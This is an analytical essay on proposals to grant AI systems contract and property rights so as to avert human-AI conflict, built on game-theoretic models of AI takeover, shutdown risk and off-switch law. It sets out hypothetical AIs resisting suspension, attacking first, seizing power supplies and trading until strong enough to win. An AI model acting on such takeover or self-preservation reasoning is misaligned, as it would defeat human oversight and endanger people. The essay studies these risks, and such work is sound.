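|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

An exploited AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting an obedient AI than by ignoring it. Both sides get more than they would from a war. But humans stay safe only by continuing to exploit the AI, because if they ignored it instead, it would gain by attacking them.

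The arrangement is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it would rather fight. Humans must get more than 3,000, or they would rather ignore the AI, which would then attack. With 5,000 to divide, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. If attacking a side that doesn't fight back brought only 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but there would be only 3,999 to divide, and the two minimums add up to 4,000. Salib and Goldstein conclude that no version of the right could keep the peace in this case.

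This conclusion depends on the total staying at 3,999 when humans exploit the AI instead of destroying it. An exploited AI still does useful work, so there may be more to share. If the total were 4,500, the AI could get 1,200 and humans 3,300, and the right would work again. So the example shows that such a right is unreliable, but not that it must fail.

The proposal also depends on AI systems trusting humans to keep respecting the right. Humans give something up for as long as they respect it, and the more generous the right is, the more they gain by withdrawing it. If they expect the AI to become stronger, they may prefer to attack while they can still win. Political scientists call this the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Spartan fear of Athens' growing power. An AI that expects humans to break their promise will attack first.

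### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary contracts between humans and AIs to prevent conflict. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time that it may use as it likes. At present, its owner could take the computing time away, forbid the deal or delete the AI for proposing it. A contract not to fight wouldn't work, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

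They illustrate the benefit with a seller whose goods are worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer. At a price of 3, both end up with 3, up from 1. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a dishonest seller can do the same to the buyer. Since each expects the other to cheat, they don't trade. If the victim can sue, cheating leaves both with 2 after compensation and legal costs, so each does better by being honest.

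Each round of trade gains each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 rounds each side has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade then yields more than any other strategy. The following table shows the result.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
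| **AI keeps trading** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Contract rights make both humans and AI systems richer, so humans would lose by withdrawing them. This is their main advantage over a right not to be deleted, which only transfers value from humans to the AI.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade reduces violence between groups of people, but they are weaker evidence about AI because neither group could copy itself at will or expect to become far more capable than the other.

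### Does trade beat attack?

In the last table, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. Mutual attack is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Contract rights have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace is possible because each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same.

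Let *T* be what each side earns in total from trade, and let *q* be the probability the AI assigns to humans trading and not attacking. Trading is then worth *q* × *T* to the AI, and attacking is worth 5,000 × *q* + 1,000 × (1 − *q*). Trading is better for the AI if it trusts humans enough that *q* is greater than 1,000 ÷ (*T* − 4,000).

| Rounds of trade | Total earned by each side | Confidence needed |
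|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 24,000 | 5% |

After 1,667 rounds, trade is worth slightly more than an attack, but only to a side that is almost certain of the other's intentions. If the two sides expect to trade for much longer, trade can be worth more than an attack even when they are more suspicious of each other.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is also the risk-dominant choice. In a game like this one, that means it is the better choice if the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate. Trade meets this standard only if it earns more than 6,000, so 5,001 is not enough. They make the same claim about a shorter example in their appendix. There, three rounds of trade earn 12, a one-sided attack earns 10, a mutual attack earns 2, and the victim of a one-sided attack gets nothing. At even odds, trading and attacking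 both earn 6 on average, so neither is risk-dominant.

The calculation of 1,667 rounds also treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Most decision-makers discount later gains, at least a little. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. But suppose each round counts *d* times as much as the one before it. Trade that never ends is then worth

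3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000, however many rounds there are.

How patient the two sides must be depends on how often they trade. With one round a day, a *d* of 0.9994 means a gain a year from now counts for about 80 per cent of a gain today, and many investors are more patient than that. With one round a year, the same *d* allows a discount of only 0.06 per cent a year. The comparison therefore depends on how much the two sides gain from trade each year relative to what they would gain from an attack. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, which would help their case.

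An attack may also become more tempting as the two sides get richer. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attacker's total is 5,000 whenever it attacks, so if an AI attacks after 1,000 rounds, the 3,000 it has already earned doesn't add to its total. A real attacker would probably keep its own savings and seize the other side's.

For example, if *d* is 0.9997, future trade is always worth 10,000. Suppose both sides save everything they earn, and a successful attacker gets 5,000 plus the other side's savings. The prize grows by 3 each round and passes 10,000 after 1,667 rounds, exactly when trade was supposed to have become the better option. The danger might come much later, because both sides would spend some of their savings and a war would destroy some of the rest. But if both sides can foresee the danger, they have a reason to attack earlier. To keep the peace, the gains from trade would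 have to grow along with the prize.

### The risk of being switched off

An AI also has less reason to value future trade if someone may switch it off first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this risk. At each step, a running AI earns a fixed reward, and humans shut it down with a certain probability. The AI can seize control, taking a one-time penalty, and never face shutdown again. Saklakov assumes the takeover always succeeds.

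Suppose the reward is 1 per step, *d* is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step. Cooperation is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. A takeover is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in carrying it out, so the AI does better by taking over if it loses less than about 49. If humans never shut the AI down, cooperation is worth 100, and the AI does better by cooperating even if it would lose nothing in a takeover.

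Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible if an AI loses nothing by taking over, because rational humans would foresee the danger and shut it down first. He puts his hopes mainly in alignment, which would make a takeover a loss by the AI's own standards.

The AI in this model gets nothing from humans except the chance to keep running. If trade with humans doubled its reward to 2 per step, and a takeover would end that extra reward, cooperation would be worth 100.5 even with a 1 per cent risk of shutdown. That is more than any takeover is worth, so Salib and Goldstein's basic idea still works when shutdown is a constant threat. If the risk rises to 2 per cent, however, the value of cooperation falls to about 67, and a takeover that costs less than 32 is again the better choice. Trade is much better at preventing takeovers if an AI that keeps its bargains can also expect to keep running.

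Giving AI systems contract and property rights seems to conflict with the wish for a reliable off-switch. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari are among those who worry that rights for AI would make such a switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues in reply that American law would allow an off-switch even for an AI with the strongest kind of legal personhood.

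Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system and saves its weights and current state so that it can resume later, while a kill-switch deletes the system. The law already lets governments restrict people's liberty to protect others, for example through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary hospitalization. They would treat the suspension of a dangerous AI similarly, with periodic or continual safety reviews to decide whether it could resume. They think permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

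Alexander and Simon also distinguish two kinds of legal person. A natural person, such as a human being, has fundamental rights that no state can revoke. A corporation exists because a state has registered it, and the state can dissolve it. They therefore see no legal obstacle to an off-switch for AI systems with the corporate-style rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

But the power that removes the legal obstacle brings back the problem of trust, because shutdown is one of the attacks the AI fears in Salib and Goldstein's game. An AI that a government can dissolve at will can't count on thousands of rounds of trade. With due process, it would have less to fear, because humans could suspend it only on evidence of danger and would have to review the decision. An AI that prepared an attack would then face a much higher risk of shutdown than one that kept its contracts.

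Alexander and Simon argue in a companion paper that corporate-style personhood suits economic exchange, but that in life-or-death conflicts only the stronger, irrevocable rights of a natural person may reliably lead to cooperation. They don't think current language models qualify, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would.

Even a reversible suspension can be a serious loss for an AI. An AI switched off for ten years misses ten years of work towards its goals, and may be unable to achieve any that had a deadline. Some AI systems might therefore resist suspension almost as hard as deletion. A legal right to switch an AI off also doesn't ensure that the switch works. Alexander and Simon reply that a cooperative AI with rights would be easier to switch off than a hostile one without them, even if those rights added paperwork.

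### Property, lawsuits and penalties

Contract rights would be worth little on their own. If an AI couldn't own property, its owner could confiscate the computing time it had just earned. The AI would also need tort rights, which allow victims to sue for wrongful harm. Otherwise anyone could threaten to destroy it unless it agreed to their terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims' assets and often targeted wealthy merchants. Foreign merchants couldn't recover their loans from a partner the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business in Portugal.

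Once an AI owns property, courts can also enforce legal duties by taking some of it away. They could fine an AI for breaking the law or bar it from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. The penalty would depend on how much the offence helped the AI escape human control, since the offence might not have harmed anyone yet.

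The proposal would withhold some rights that people have. An AI with a right to reproduce could copy itself until AIs far outnumbered humans, and one with full privacy could secretly develop dangerous abilities. The proposal makes no firm recommendation about political rights. Foreign companies can't vote, but governments rarely tax them so heavily that their contracts become worthless, because that would drive away useful trade.

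If one of a thousand identical copies of an AI system broke a contract, a court would also have to decide whether the other 999 owed compensation. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, although they think copies that share goals and can coordinate may be best treated as one decision-maker. That works for their game-theoretic model, but in court, fining every copy might punish some that had kept their promises, and fining only one might barely affect the group.

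The most serious objection is that contracts and property would help an AI become powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to grow stronger, and attack once humans no longer had a chance of winning. They still expect rights to reduce the overall danger, because in their model an AI without rights would attack sooner.

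This reply depends on the first table's assumption that doing nothing makes war certain. If humans could probably have kept control of the AI without giving it rights, granting them might turn a manageable risk into a serious one. Salib and Goldstein would classify such an AI as weak and expect its earnings to make little difference. But they admit that it will be hard to tell when the first moderately powerful systems are about to arrive.

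### What humans could still sell

Trade can keep the peace only as long as humans have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually become better than humans at every valuable task, but they think trade could continue because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others by spending time or resources on it.

Suppose Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster at both jobs, yet she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

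Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its servers. If it was short of computer chips, using some to steer repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so in return for their work the AI could give them something it can spare, such as the formula for a vaccine.

If an AI were short of energy, humans would be a burden to it because they need energy to survive. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. A more capable AI might solve the shortage, for example by inventing fusion reactors, but the theory does not guarantee this.

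Peace could also leave humans with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI instead has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 72 per cent from a war and humans only 8, so humans would be better off accepting 9 per cent than fighting.

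In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when a peaceful bargain leaves humans better off than they were before AI. In his model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes human work more productive, so humans can live as well as before on a smaller share. The AI works at full productivity only if humans get enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure it uses. Without that labour and infrastructure, it keeps a fraction of its productivity, and Mohseni calls this fraction the AI's independence.

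Suppose humans need a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, and this is also enough to maintain what the AI needs from them. If the AI gives them that quarter, it can use the rest at full productivity and produce 75 per cent of the maximum output. With an independence of 60 per cent, it would produce only 60 per cent of the maximum by taking everything, so it does better by giving humans their share. With an independence of 80 per cent, it would produce 80 per cent alone, so it would accept only deals that gave humans less than 20 per cent of the resources. Those deals would be peaceful, but humans would be worse off than before AI.

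This example assumes that the AI doesn't care about humans and that humans can't hurt it. If humans can hurt it, they have a second kind of leverage. Even a fully independent AI might leave them their quarter if they could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. Salib and Goldstein suggest developing such defences, including an imperfect off-switch and a "dead hand" system that would cripple advanced chip production after an AI takeover. Mohseni expects this leverage to shrink as an AI becomes more productive, because the same damage would be a smaller fraction of its output.

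Without either kind of leverage, humans stay as well off as before only if the AI cares enough about them, so alignment is necessary again. Mohseni adds that alignment may not last by itself. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, they will take over unless they are reliably penalised, for instance by developers retiring them or customers leaving.

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes less dependent on humans as it becomes more capable, but acknowledges that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. In his model, as in Salib and Goldstein's argument, greater ability alone doesn't end useful trade. Salib and Goldstein also exclude AI systems that need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. The dispute is therefore mainly about how long humans will have enough leverage. Contract rights might give people more time to solve alignment, but Mohseni's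 argument is a good reason not to rely on them permanently.

### When to grant rights, and states that refuse

Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans and AI systems would start trading without a change in the law, however valuable the trade might be. They think a judge is unlikely to enforce a contract for an AI that the law treats as property, even if enforcing it would be sensible. Changing the law takes time, so they want to start before a dangerous system exists.

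Legal rights could also help with trust. In a stag hunt, each side needs to know what the other will do. A public law can serve as a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. An AI would learn from the law that humans intended to trade, much as drivers learn from traffic rules which side of the road others will use.

The signal would be more convincing if humans sent it early. Humans can exploit a weak AI with little risk, so they give something up by granting it rights, and an insincere promise would usually require a smaller sacrifice. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting contract rights as soon as an AI can reliably use them to its own benefit. They compare today's systems to children, who can cancel most contracts in most American states because they might agree to foolish ones. Claudius, which sold tungsten cubes at a loss in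 Anthropic's office shop, would have benefited from a similar right to cancel.

Rights granted early might be hard to withdraw if they proved to be a mistake. Salib and Goldstein consider this risk small because they expect people to unite against AI rights after a serious attack. But AIs can rely less on rights that humans can easily withdraw. If all AIs could lose their property because one of them attacked, each would have to trust the other AIs as well as the humans.

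Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho denied AI personhood by law in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. All three laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so they were not only a response to AI.

Such laws matter for this proposal because state law mostly governs contracts, property and torts in the United States. An AI could not enforce a contract in its own name in a state that refused to recognise it as a person. A company remains a legal person even if an AI manages it, but the company owns the money and its human owners can replace the AI.

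Legislatures can repeal bans on AI personhood. But by Salib and Goldstein's own reasoning, laws also signal what humans intend, so an AI could reasonably treat such a ban as evidence that humans don't plan to trade with it.
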